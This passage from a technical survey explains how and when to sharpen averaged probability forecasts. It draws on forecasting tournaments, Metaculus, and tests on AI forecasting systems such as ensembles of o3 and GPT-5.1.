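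Applying the factor to log-odds avoids impossible probabilities, but the theorem doesn't justify it. Sevilla proposed this step and presented it as a separate argument. Centring on 50% departs further from the theorem when the base rate isn't 50%. Neyman, who commented on a draft, doubted whether the approximation ratio was the right goal and whether a "baseline" in log-odds had a clear meaning, and advised choosing the factor from data. Still, sharpening the average log-odds away from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor reduced log loss on Metaculus questions from 0.370 to 0.351. The factor fitted to those same questions did only slightly better, at 0.350. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, multiplying the log-odds by a fixed 1.73, the same √3, slightly worsened averaged AI forecasts.

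In a comment on Sevilla's post, one of the theorem's authors suggested that a better rule would sharpen less when the experts' forecasts vary less, because agreement suggests that the experts share evidence. The slope formula already does this for calibrated supervisors.

### What the forecasts alone can't show

Neyman and Roughgarden's factor requires a known base rate. Chen and colleagues asked how to combine two experts' forecasts when the base rate is unknown. They assumed that the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, which is the most favourable case for sharpening. If the base rate were known, the answer would be to multiply the average log-odds by 2. Without it, the best rule they found gives each expert's log-odds a weight of 0.517, which multiplies the average by only 1.03.

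This is because the right answer depends so heavily on the base rate. In the bill example, two forecasts of 80% could imply anything from 64% to 98%, so a rule that must be safe for every base rate can't move far from 80%. In the worst case, this rule's expected squared distance from the best possible forecast is 0.0226, compared with 0.0625 for plain averaging, and no rule can get below 0.0225. Even a rough estimate of the base rate can therefore help more than a better theory of the factor.

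They also studied events that stay uncertain even when the underlying situation is known, as when a weather pattern makes rain likely but not certain. If the base rate is known, their recommended rule is

L(combined) = 0.656 × L(first forecast) + 0.656 × L(second forecast) − 0.498 × L(b).

With a base rate of 50%, this is a factor of 1.31, close to Neyman and Roughgarden's 1.29 for two experts, although the assumptions differ. But rules designed for the worst case can behave oddly in ordinary cases. If the base rate and both forecasts are 90%, this rule returns 86%, although nothing in the forecasts justifies going below 90%.

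If the experts' evidence can be related in any way, including as in the two-bit example, no rule has a useful guarantee. Chen and colleagues show that the best worst-case distance is then 0.25, which one can achieve by ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%. Knowing how often each expert gives each forecast doesn't help, because both experts in the two-bit example always say 50%.

If the supervisors are calibrated, a record of how often each combination of their forecasts occurs can help, as in the example where two rain forecasts of 1/3 implied no rain. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* gives a general method for using such a record. The method finds which event frequencies, for each combination of forecasts, are compatible with every expert being calibrated, then chooses the decisions that do best under the least favourable of those frequencies. This is a linear program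 that a computer can solve quickly. If combinations of forecasts keep occurring at stable rates, the method can also learn from past forecasts without seeing outcomes. However, it relies on the experts being calibrated, and its result can still fall short of what someone who knew their evidence could achieve.

Asking the experts different questions can achieve much more. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who each know one private number and one number that they all share. They forecast the sum of all these numbers. Each number is zero on average, so each expert reports the sum of the two they know. Suppose three experts report 3, 1 and 5. If the shared number is 0, the right answer is 9, which is three times the average report. If the shared number is 2, the private numbers are 1, −1 and 3, and the right answer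 is 5. No single factor for scaling the average is right in both cases. But asking expert 1 to predict expert 2's report reveals the shared number, because expert 1 has no other information about what expert 2 will say. That one extra answer, combined with the three reports, gives the exact sum.

In their more general model, any subset of the experts can share a piece of evidence. One well-chosen question per expert is enough to recover everything the group knows. With fewer questions than experts, the worst-case loss is 1 − (questions/experts) of the possible improvement, so asking ten experts four questions in total could lose 60% of it. Some questions can be hard to answer because they ask what one expert expects another to expect about a third. The model also assumes that the experts understand how evidence is distributed among them. Annotators paid by the label probably don't, but they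 could answer Peker and Wilkening's simpler question about the average of the others' answers.

### Fitting the factor to outcomes

When some of the questions have resolved, developers can estimate the sharpening factor directly. For each resolved question, they compute x = L(average) − L(b), then run a logistic regression of the outcomes on x, with L(b) as a fixed offset and no intercept. The coefficient on x is the sharpening factor. Adding an intercept turns this into Platt scaling, which also corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, but requires estimating a second parameter from the same data. To correct a trained model, developers should use the model's own outputs in the regression instead of the supervisors' average, because the two can need opposite corrections.

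The standard error of the fitted factor is approximately

1 / √(sum of q(1 − q)x² over the resolved questions),

where q is the sharpened forecast. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the average forecast is always 70% or 30%, and the true factor is 1.73. The answer that the average favours is then right 81% of the time. In 100 questions it will typically be right between 77 and 85 times. The fitted factor would be 1.43 with 77 correct and 2.05 with 85, so ordinary luck can move it a long way.

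| Resolved questions | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of fitted factors | A fitted factor of 1.73 after pulling it towards 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.5 to 2.9 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 1.53 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 1.67 |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.72 |

With 25 questions, the fitted factor could easily come out below 1 even if the forecasts need substantial sharpening. Collecting more labels for the same 25 questions won't help much, because the uncertainty comes from the outcomes. Ten questions about one election provide less information than ten unrelated ones, since they tend to resolve together. Forecasts close to the base rate also provide little information about the factor. If the averages in this example were 55% and 45%, the standard error with 100 questions would be 1.0 instead of 0.30.

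The last column of the table combines the fitted factor with a prior guess that the true factor is near 1:

d = 1 + (fitted factor − 1) × s² / (s² + SE²).

SE is the standard error, and s is how far from 1 the developer expected the factor to lie before seeing any outcomes. The table uses s = 0.5. With few outcomes, the formula keeps the result close to the unsharpened average, and with thousands it leaves the fitted factor almost unchanged. Adding a penalty on (d − 1)² to the regression has nearly the same effect.

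There are two reasons to pull the sharpening factor towards 1. Using a factor of 1 requires no assumption about how much evidence the supervisors share, and unnecessary sharpening increases expected log loss more than failing to sharpen when it is warranted, especially for confident forecasts. When the average forecast is 70%, using a factor of 1.73 when the right one is 1 adds 0.037 to the expected log loss, and the opposite mistake adds 0.033. When the average is 90%, the figures are 0.077 and 0.048.

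A fixed factor from theory has no sampling error, but it can be wrong by any amount. If a developer thinks a theoretical factor is typically off by about 0.5, the fitted factor in this example becomes more accurate after roughly 40 resolved questions. Until then, the theoretical factor is more useful as the value to pull the fitted factor towards. That value could reasonably be 1.3 or 1.5 for supervisors who demonstrably worked from separate documents, but it should stay at 1 for annotators who all looked at the same photograph.

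## What happened when human forecasts were sharpened

The largest test of sharpening on human forecasts was IARPA's forecasting tournaments, which ran from 2011 to 2015. University groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania, won in each of the first two years with an algorithm that sharpened the average of its volunteers' forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. But the project also trained its forecasters, put some of them in teams and gave the best ones more weight, so those figures don't measure the effect of sharpening alone.

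### The geopolitical tournaments

Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests before they could start. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. People could revise their forecasts until a question closed. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions in the four seasons, 482 in all.

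*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's first season, which had more than 2,000 forecasters. The researchers tried three changes to the plain average: giving more weight to people who did well on tests, giving less weight to old forecasts, and sharpening the result away from 50%. Sharpening helped the most. They used a very large factor, between 3 and 4; a factor of 3.5 turns 70% into 95%.

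Averaging the forecasts and then sharpening the result worked much better than sharpening each forecast before averaging, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. The median was a close second to the sharpened average. Random error pulls the median towards 50% less than it pulls the mean, so this result suggests that random error, and not only separate evidence, made the plain average too cautious.

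Ungar and colleagues expected the best sharpening factor to vary with the subject. Experts can't predict exchange rates much better than an ordinary reader of the financial press, so averaging forecasts loses little private knowledge. It loses more when the question is about a rigged election in an obscure country, where somebody knows the answer but most forecasters don't. They also noted that it may be best not to sharpen at all if every forecaster gives the same probability.

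Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a formula with one adjustable factor from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. The formula was more accurate than several widely used methods on 69 events with more than 1,300 forecasters. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* notes that the theoretical factor of √3, about 1.73, lies within the 2014 team's confidence interval for the best factor. It also warns that the team found the best factor in hindsight. Once outcomes are known, some factor will improve any set of forecasts except one that needs no correction.

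Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, reduced this problem by testing each factor on questions they had not used to choose it. They divided 462 tournament questions into ten parts, fitted the correction on nine and scored it on the tenth, then repeated this for each part. About 500 people had forecast each question, and the plain mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.098. Sharpening the mean by a factor of about 3.4, with an intercept that could move the centre away from 50%, reduced the score to 0.061. Sharpening improved the forecast on about 85% of the questions.

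This is strong evidence that the plain mean was too cautious, but weaker evidence about how well the same factor would do next year, because the nine parts used to fit it included questions from the same period as the tenth, and sometimes later ones.

The more accurate methods also made more extreme errors. The potential size of such errors is clear from a first-season question, which asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved to yes. The project's trained teams scored 1.44 on the tournament's Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used so far. A constant forecast of 15%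 would have scored about the same. Sharpening 15% by a factor of 3.4 gives 0.3%, which would have raised the Brier score to 1.99 and the log loss from 1.9 to 5.9. Powell and colleagues compared the methods by Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one such error.

Powell and colleagues also found that the best correction depends on more than the average forecast. If most people say 20% but a few say 95%, the few may have seen something decisive. The researchers therefore added a term for how lopsided the forecasts were, beyond what one would expect from their mean and spread. The fitted term moved the result towards the minority, so these minorities tended to be well informed. With this adjustment, the factor rose to 4.8 and the Brier score fell to 0.046. The adjustment requires the individual forecasts, so a developer who has kept only averaged labels can't make it.

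The same method worked on 500 general-knowledge statements, such as "Microwaves contain more energy than visible light", which is false. About 100 people judged each one. The best factor was about 4, and the share of statements with a forecast on the correct side of 50% rose from about 75% to 85%. Sharpening away from 50% can't move a forecast across 50%, so that gain came from the intercept. The intercept helped because the mean forecast was above 50% for about three-quarters of the statements, though only half were true.

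### Overconfident people and cautious averages

The tournament volunteers were slightly overconfident as individuals. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared how confident people were in their favoured answer with how often they were right. In each of the first two seasons, they were right less often than their confidence implied, at every confidence level. The gap was widest for forecasts of 100%, which were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open and about 90% in the last fifth.

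The slope formula shows that an average of overconfident forecasts can still be too cautious if the forecasters disagree enough. Here, hundreds of people had read different things and made different mistakes, and they evidently disagreed enough for this to happen. The average of three equally overconfident annotators could easily need to be made less confident instead.

### Teams and elite forecasters

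If sharpening works by making up for evidence that forecasters didn't share, it should help less when they work together. We can check this because the project randomly assigned people to teams and put each season's top 2%, the "superforecasters", on elite teams the next season.

Atanasov and colleagues fitted separate factors for ordinary and elite teams using the first three seasons, then applied them to the fourth season's 136 questions. Their full algorithm also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The Brier scores below use the tournament's scale of 0 to 2.

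| Crowd in season four | Sharpening factor | Brier score of the simple average | Brier score of the full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams (430 people) | 1.5 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Elite teams (139 people) | 1.32 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

These factors are far below the first season's 3 to 4. One likely reason is that Atanasov and colleagues fitted them last, after selecting recent forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. The most accurate member of an ordinary team counted about 16 times as much as the median member. Much of the excess caution in a plain average comes from out-of-date or poorly informed forecasts, so these steps left less for sharpening to correct.

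The elite teams needed a smaller factor than the ordinary ones, as the information theory predicts. But both groups could share evidence, and the elite teams differed in other ways. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters averaged 7.8 predictions per question in the second season, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their averages therefore contained fewer stale forecasts, which would also reduce the factor. The comparison does not include a factor fitted in the same way to people who worked alone.

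Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, come closer to isolating the effect of sharing. They assembled crowds of ten from the tournament records and varied how many were teammates. They compared a plain average of the forecasts' probits, which are much like log-odds, with a Bayesian method that usually sharpens that average. The Bayesian method uses the spread of the forecasts to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from separate evidence and how much from error. It did well when most of the crowd worked alone, but worse than the plain average when almost everyone was on the same team. The researchers attribute this to the method's assumption that forecasters always hold some separate evidence. Teammates have already exchanged most of theirs, so their remaining disagreement is mainly error, and sharpening amplifies that error.

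The published figures don't support the claim, made in some forum posts, that sharpening hurt the best forecasters. The sharpening factor for elite teams was above 1, although their improvement from 0.166 to 0.156 also reflects the other parts of the algorithm. In the study by Satopää and colleagues, the differences between methods for superforecasters were small and not statistically significant. Plain averaging did about as well as methods fitted to past outcomes, except shortly before a question resolved. The evidence supports only slight sharpening for elite teams, but it doesn't show that slight sharpening does harm.

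Sharpening did help an elite prediction market, in which 122 superforecasters traded contracts on the events. Atanasov and colleagues sharpened its prices by a factor of 1.32, which improved their Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. That factor had worked best on a market of ordinary forecasters in the previous season, so the gain doesn't depend on hindsight.

The best factor in hindsight was 1.75, which would have given 0.158. The cautious factor therefore achieved 80% of the possible improvement. The best factor can change between seasons, and here it changed because a different group of people was trading.

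The market's caution may have come more from its trading software than from separate evidence. Traders dealt with an automated market maker that raised the price gradually as they bought. Buying 100 shares of a contract priced at $50 moved its price only to $59.87. Traders with limited play money might stop before the price reached their own estimate, and sharpening would then correct for the software's gradual price changes. As an alternative to sharpening, Atanasov and colleagues suggest letting each trade move the price further.

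All these comparisons rest on fewer independent events than questions, because several questions may concern the same war or election. Suppose the 136 questions came in groups of four, and forecast errors within each group had a correlation of 0.3. They would then provide about as much information as 136 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 72 unrelated questions, and the standard error of the fitted factor would be 38% larger.

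### Bias, information and noise

Brier scores show whether sharpening helped, but not why. Satopää and colleagues separate three reasons with what they call the bias-information-noise model. It extends the partial information model, in which an event happens if all the evidence about it adds up to more than zero. Call that total Z*, and call the total in a forecaster's head Z. Z can include irrelevant signals as well as relevant ones. The model then defines

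- bias as the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*, which is positive if the forecaster leans towards yes;
- information as the covariance of Z with Z*, or how far the forecaster's total moves with the true one;
- noise as the rest of the variance of Z.

Satopää and colleagues estimated these quantities from the tournament's forecasts and outcomes. They treated each method of combining forecasts as another forecaster, then calculated how much of its improvement over a typical individual came from each source.

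Averaging forecasts helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Thirty days before questions resolved, averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone reduced noise enough to improve their expected Brier score by about 0.07. But the average was also more biased and less informed than the individual forecasts, which worsened the score by about 0.02 and left a net gain of 0.05. Averaging the probits instead avoided nearly all of the 0.02 loss.

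Satopää and colleagues tested sharpening with a correction that multiplies the average probit by a fitted slope and adds a fitted intercept. They also combined it with weights that favored recent forecasts and accurate forecasters. In the combined method, the correction accounted for essentially all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the weights reduced noise. The correction alone did about as well as the more complicated combinations.

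"Information" here refers to the covariance. Multiplying every average by the same positive number leaves the questions in the same order, from least to most likely, so it can't recover a fact the average has lost. It increases the covariance because the forecasts move further in the right direction. This makes better use of what the average contains, but a method that examined the individual forecasts could do more.

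The reduction in bias raises doubt about how strongly the tournaments support the theory of separate evidence. Satopää and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They found that individual forecasts, not only the averages, were too close to 50%, especially for distant events. Only about 20% of the events in Powell and colleagues' data happened, so pushing forecasts away from 50% mostly meant pushing them towards "no". That would improve the forecasts of people who overestimate the chance of change, even if they all had the same evidence.

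If the volunteers had started from that base rate of 20% and each found separate evidence for an event, an average of 35% should have been raised, but sharpening it away from 50% would have lowered it. The method worked in the tournaments, which suggests that many of them didn't start from the base rate. When supervisors know the base rate and use it, their average may need to be sharpened away from a point other than 50%.

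The fitted correction sometimes added noise, particularly for distant events and for untrained teams. Satopää and colleagues had the least data on those teams, and they suggest that the correction had overfitted the past questions. They propose penalising large corrections when fitting, which is similar to pulling the factor towards 1.

### The Metaculus dispute

Sharpening helped less on Metaculus than in the tournaments. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes Sevilla's test, in which multiplying the average log-odds by 1.55, the best factor in hindsight, reduced the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.111. It reduced the log loss by 0.020, half the reduction already achieved by giving more weight to recent forecasts.

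Larger factors did not carry over well from politics. When a forum member tried a factor of 2.5 on 847 Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log loss worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. Under log loss, the few confident mistakes outweighed the many small improvements.

A critic of Sevilla's recommendation objected that Metaculus forecasters had become less underconfident. By the site's own measure, they had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since. A factor fitted to the whole history would mostly correct underconfidence that they no longer had. The critic added that people on Metaculus can see one another's forecasts, so their evidence overlaps more than that of people who answer privately.

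Part of this objection also applies to the √3 factor, which Sevilla took from theory instead of fitting it to the site's questions. It can't be overfitted to those questions, but its good score on 899 past questions still reflects the years when the crowd was more cautious. The share of questions resolving to yes was fairly stable, but that doesn't show that the forecasters' confidence was stable.

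Sevilla replied that a crowd's confidence probably changes gradually, so one could keep refitting the factor to the latest 100 resolved questions. Sevilla put the chance that this would beat the unsharpened average over the next 100 questions at about 70%. The critic tried the method on roughly the latest 200 questions, and it did only marginally better than the unsharpened average log-odds and the median. That difference is too small to settle whether refitting helps. With 100 questions, the standard error of a fitted factor can easily be 0.3, too large to distinguish a slightly cautious crowd from a calibrated one.

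How sure a forecaster needs to be before sharpening depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose the average is 80%, and the crowd either still needs a factor of 1.55 or is now calibrated. Sharpening raises the forecast to 90%. This reduces the expected log loss by 0.033 if the crowd is still too cautious, and increases it by 0.040 if the crowd is calibrated. Sharpening is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the crowd is still too cautious is above 54%. Sevilla's 70% would justify it, but a forecaster who gave more weight to the improvement since 2020 could reasonably leave the average alone or use a much smaller factor.

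## What happened when AI predictions were sharpened

Two tests multiplied the log-odds of AI forecasts by √3, about 1.73, the value that Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case factor approaches for large groups. This correction made one system's forecasts more accurate and another's slightly less accurate.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tested the factor on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets such as stock prices and economic statistics. The system had to answer as if the date were 21 July 2024. For each question, ten agents built on OpenAI's o3 model independently searched the news and gave a probability. One forecast picked at random had an average Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of all ten scored 0.1140. Sharpening by √3 reduced the score to 0.1076.

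They compared this with corrections fitted to outcomes. They fitted one set on the same 498 questions, leaving out each question in turn, and another on an older forecasting benchmark. One of the fitted methods was isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls as the forecast rises.

| Correction (uncorrected score: 0.1140) | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted to the same questions | Fitted to the older benchmark |
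|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Sharpening the average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed factor did almost as well as Platt scaling fitted to the same questions. Platt scaling fitted to the older benchmark achieved only about half of that improvement, and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its benefit when it was fitted on one benchmark and applied to another. A flexible curve can capture more of the patterns in one set of questions, but more of those patterns may be peculiar to that set.

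The size of the improvement from sharpening is uncertain. The full system also has a supervisor agent, which runs extra searches to settle disagreements among the ten forecasts and alone reduces the score to 0.1125. The table's score for sharpening, 0.1076, is the same as the full system's, so it may include the supervisor's contribution. If so, sharpening improved the score by 0.0049 instead of 0.0064. The version that sharpens the average log-odds cannot include a supervisor and still reached 0.1085, although part of that gain may come from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities.

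In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for the AI forecasts and 1.72 for the median forecast of the human superforecasters, about eight of whom had answered each of the same questions. Both factors were calculated from the same questions used to score them, and many of those questions were related. Several asked about the weather in different French cities over the same weeks, for example, so the 498 questions provide less evidence than 498 unrelated questions would.

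### Hedging or separate evidence

Alur and colleagues believe that language models hedge towards 50%, and they give two examples of o3's reasoning. One question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month, which it did. The model put the share of months in which the index rises at about 61%, started from 62% and lowered its answer to 60%. The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later, which he did. The model estimated that the record had a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week, but answered 97% after taking off a final percentage point to allow for unknowns.

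Neither example is strong evidence of hedging. The bond forecast is close to the base rate of 61%. Sharpening it away from 50% would raise it to 67%, which nothing in the model's reasoning supports, while sharpening it away from the base rate would lower it slightly, to 59%. In the swimming example, the Paris Olympics fell within the month, so 97% was not obviously too low.

The scores themselves are better evidence. For any question, the average Brier score of ten separate forecasts exceeds the score of their mean by exactly the variance of the ten forecasts. Averaged over questions, that variance is the W in the slope formula for calibrated supervisors, and here it is about 0.1182 − 0.1140 = 0.0042. The report on the system does not give the variance of the means from question to question. If their standard deviation was 25 percentage points, the formula gives

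1 + 0.0042 / 0.0625 = 1.07.

Even a standard deviation of 15 points would give a sharpening factor of only 1.19. If each run had been calibrated, averaging ten of them would have justified moving a 70% forecast to 71% or, at most, 74%. Sharpening by √3 moved such forecasts to 81% and improved the score, so most of the caution must have been in the individual forecasts before averaging. In the human tournaments, by contrast, individuals were slightly overconfident and the averages were too cautious.

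The reason the individual forecasts were so cautious is still unknown. Alur and colleagues suspect training on human feedback, but they did not compare a model before and after that training. They found that simple changes to the prompt had little effect on this caution.

### The same factor on GPT-5.1

Kate Yuan and Alur led the second test, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They used GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, with a web search tool limited to sources from before each question's release. One appendix describes the sharpened forecasts as ensemble means, but their score before sharpening, 0.1517, is that of a single run per question. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417.

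| | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| ForecastBench questions | 498, forecast as of July 2024 | 1,587, released May to July 2026 |
| Weight of prediction-market questions in the score | 15% | 50% |
| Forecast before sharpening | Mean of ten runs | One run |
| Brier score before sharpening | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after sharpening | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

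The increase of 0.0025 is small, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant. They also tried only one sharpening factor, √3. If events forecast at 70% happened 73% of the time, the forecasts would be slightly too cautious, and a factor of 1.17 would correct them. Sharpening by √3 would still make them worse, because it would move 70% to 81%, which is further from 73%. The result is therefore evidence against using √3 for these forecasts, but not against all sharpening.

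Averaging is the most likely reason for the different results, although neither study tested it. Averaging ten runs improved the score by about 0.010 for GPT-5.1 and 0.004 for o3. By the same reasoning as before, a single run typically differed from the model's average answer by about 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 7 for o3. Averaging ten runs divides the variance of this random error by ten, so the single forecasts in the second test had more than 20 times as much random variance as the averages in the first.

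Sharpening amplifies the random error in a single run. Suppose the model's average answer is 65% and the true chance is 72%. Sharpening the average by a factor of √3 gives 74.5%, which reduces its expected excess Brier score from 0.005 to 0.001. But single runs might give 55% or 75%. Sharpening turns these into 59% and 87%, and their average excess rises from 0.015 to 0.020. A developer can therefore need to sharpen the average of a model's answers but not a single answer from the same model.

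There is direct evidence that the single runs were noisy. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about each event and, separately, about its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by 22 points (root mean square). Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the gap to 11 points, while sharpening the single runs increased it to 27. The evidence on shrinking is mixed. Pulling each forecast towards the mean of a group of related questions, and pulling harder where the runs disagreed more, improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1492. A simpler form of shrinking, applied to log-odds, worsened it to 0.1552.

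Other differences may also have contributed. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. Its prompt described it as a well-calibrated forecaster and included a warning that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. Market questions also had much more weight in the second test, which matters if models are more confident about them. Sharpening the mean of the ten GPT-5.1 runs, which the researchers had already computed, would be the simplest way to separate these explanations. If that improved on 0.1417, the noise in single runs would explain most of the conflict.

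### Different kinds of question

A single factor can also fail because a system is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system that tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. The paper gives no figures for the two sources. In the system's main configuration, the DBnomics forecasts came from a simple statistical model that compared past patterns in the data, because the language model struggled with seasonal series such as temperatures. The difference in confidence may therefore be due as much to the forecasting methods as to the kinds of question.

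Murphy corrected the forecasts with a version of Platt scaling that has one slope for all questions and a separate intercept for each source. The intercepts can correct a source whose forecasts are all too high or too low, but they can't sharpen one source's forecasts while shrinking another's toward 50%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds, for instance, moves 80% to 87%, which is further from 50%, and 20% to 29%, which is closer to it. Correcting opposite errors in confidence would require a separate slope for each source and enough resolved questions to estimate each slope.

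In these experiments, calibration made no clear difference to the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It raised the score of another model, Kimi K2.5, by 1.5 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. When Kimi K2.5's input also included the market price, the gain fell to 0.7 points. Murphy suggests that the price is an informative starting point that leaves less to correct. A developer who adds market prices to a model's input should therefore refit the sharpening factor.

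The agent's design can matter just as much. In Murphy's system, the model keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. On market questions, this reduced the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs from 9 points to 3, but GPT-5.4's spread rose slightly. A sharpening factor that suits one version of a system may be wrong for the next, even if the underlying model stays the same.

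### Weights for pairs of models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) learned how much weight to give each model instead of choosing a factor in advance. They took 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench and arranged them in 16 overlapping groups, so that every model in a group had answered the same questions. Within each group, they set aside the most accurate model and tested whether combining two of the others could match it. They learned the weights on half of the data and scored the forecasts on the other half.

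One method took a weighted sum of the two models' log-odds, and another took a weighted sum of their probabilities. The weights didn't have to sum to 1. In the log-odds method, the sum of the weights is the sharpening factor. Two weights of 0.5 give the plain average, and weights that sum to 1.73 would reproduce the √3 correction.

| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
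|---|---|---|
| Plain average of probabilities | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Peng and colleagues published the weights for the best pair of models in each of nine groups that had at least 4,000 forecasts in common. The weights apply to the forecasts' log-odds and sum to between 0.65 and 0.85 in every group, so the combined forecasts needed to be shrunk towards 50% rather than sharpened. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, the weights sum to 0.77, so if both models forecast 80%, the combined forecast is 74%.

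A comparison of fixed rules in the same nine groups supports the same conclusion. A rule from Chen and colleagues' theoretical work, which here multiplies the average log-odds by 1.12, matched or beat both models in 40 of 97 pairs. The unsharpened average did so in 50 pairs, and the learned weights did so in all 97. The learned weights did better partly because they favored the better model, so their advantage does not measure the effect of shrinking alone.

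The weights on probabilities also sum to less than 1, between 0.66 and 0.79 for the best pairs, but here that lowers every forecast. With a sum of 0.66, two forecasts of 80% become 53%, which is closer to 50%, and two forecasts of 20% become 13%, which is further from it. This is the right correction for models that tend to overestimate probabilities. The benchmark includes many combined questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, and the models may not have allowed enough for such events being rarer than either event alone. That would explain why learned weights worked much better on probabilities than on log-odds, where the method could only move forecasts towards or away from 50%. Adding an intercept to the log-odds formula would test this explanation.

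These results are compatible with those for the AIA Forecaster. The nine groups included neither o3 nor GPT-5.1, and some of their models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are much older. Each forecast also came from a separate model, whereas the AIA Forecaster averaged ten runs. Peng and colleagues split the data at random by subquestion, so two parts of one combined question could fall on opposite sides of the split, and the reported gains may be somewhat too large as a result.

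### How far the models' errors overlap

Using several different models should provide more separate evidence than running one model several times, but the difference may be small for the best models. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Aitchison and colleagues that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker models with more varied forecasts can add more to a group. They also cite a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more they correlate with the average forecast of human crowds. Some of that correlation is harmless, since accurate forecasts of the same events will be similar, but it still limits how much sharpening the average can justify. If calibrated models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the slope formula gives at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, however many models a developer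 adds.

Adding models soon stopped helping in Peng and colleagues' experiments. When they combined the models' probabilities using learned weights, they found a pair of weaker models that matched the strongest one in 11 of the 16 groups. Using three models, they succeeded in 12 groups, and using four or five, in 11 again. Overlapping evidence would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of estimating more weights from the same data.

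Evidence can overlap within a single run too. Murphy tried updating the odds by Bayes' rule after each web search, using a language model to judge how well the search results fitted each possible outcome. If the searches had provided independent evidence, and the model had judged its strength correctly, Murphy could have added their contributions to the log-odds in full. In the best version, though, Murphy multiplied the total by 0.35. News articles often repeat one another, so counting each one in full would make the forecast far too confident. The language model may also have overstated the strength of individual results, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Murphy chose the multiplier on the same 80 questions used to score it.

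Runs of one model can still find different evidence when each chooses its own searches. One of Murphy's questions was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs averaged 57%. One of them recognised that the site used fixed map images, which are slow to change, and answered 28%. The other four missed this. The name did not appear in time. Sharpening the average would have moved it to 62%, further from the best-informed run's 28%.

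A system that reads the runs' reasoning can sometimes do better than one that uses only their probabilities. In the AIA Forecaster, the supervisor replaced the average with its own revised forecast only when it had high confidence in that forecast, and this improved the score slightly, from 0.1140 to 0.1125. A supervisor that read the forecasts without searching again scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. Murphy tried a similar method and also found it worse than averaging.

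*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* took this further by training a smaller model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for groups of related questions. The model reached a Brier score of 0.1375 when it could read the reasoning and 0.1476 when it saw only the questions and probabilities. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, which was not significantly worse than the version that read the reasoning. But the gap between the two versions shows how much useful information in the reasoning is unavailable to a formula that uses only the probabilities.

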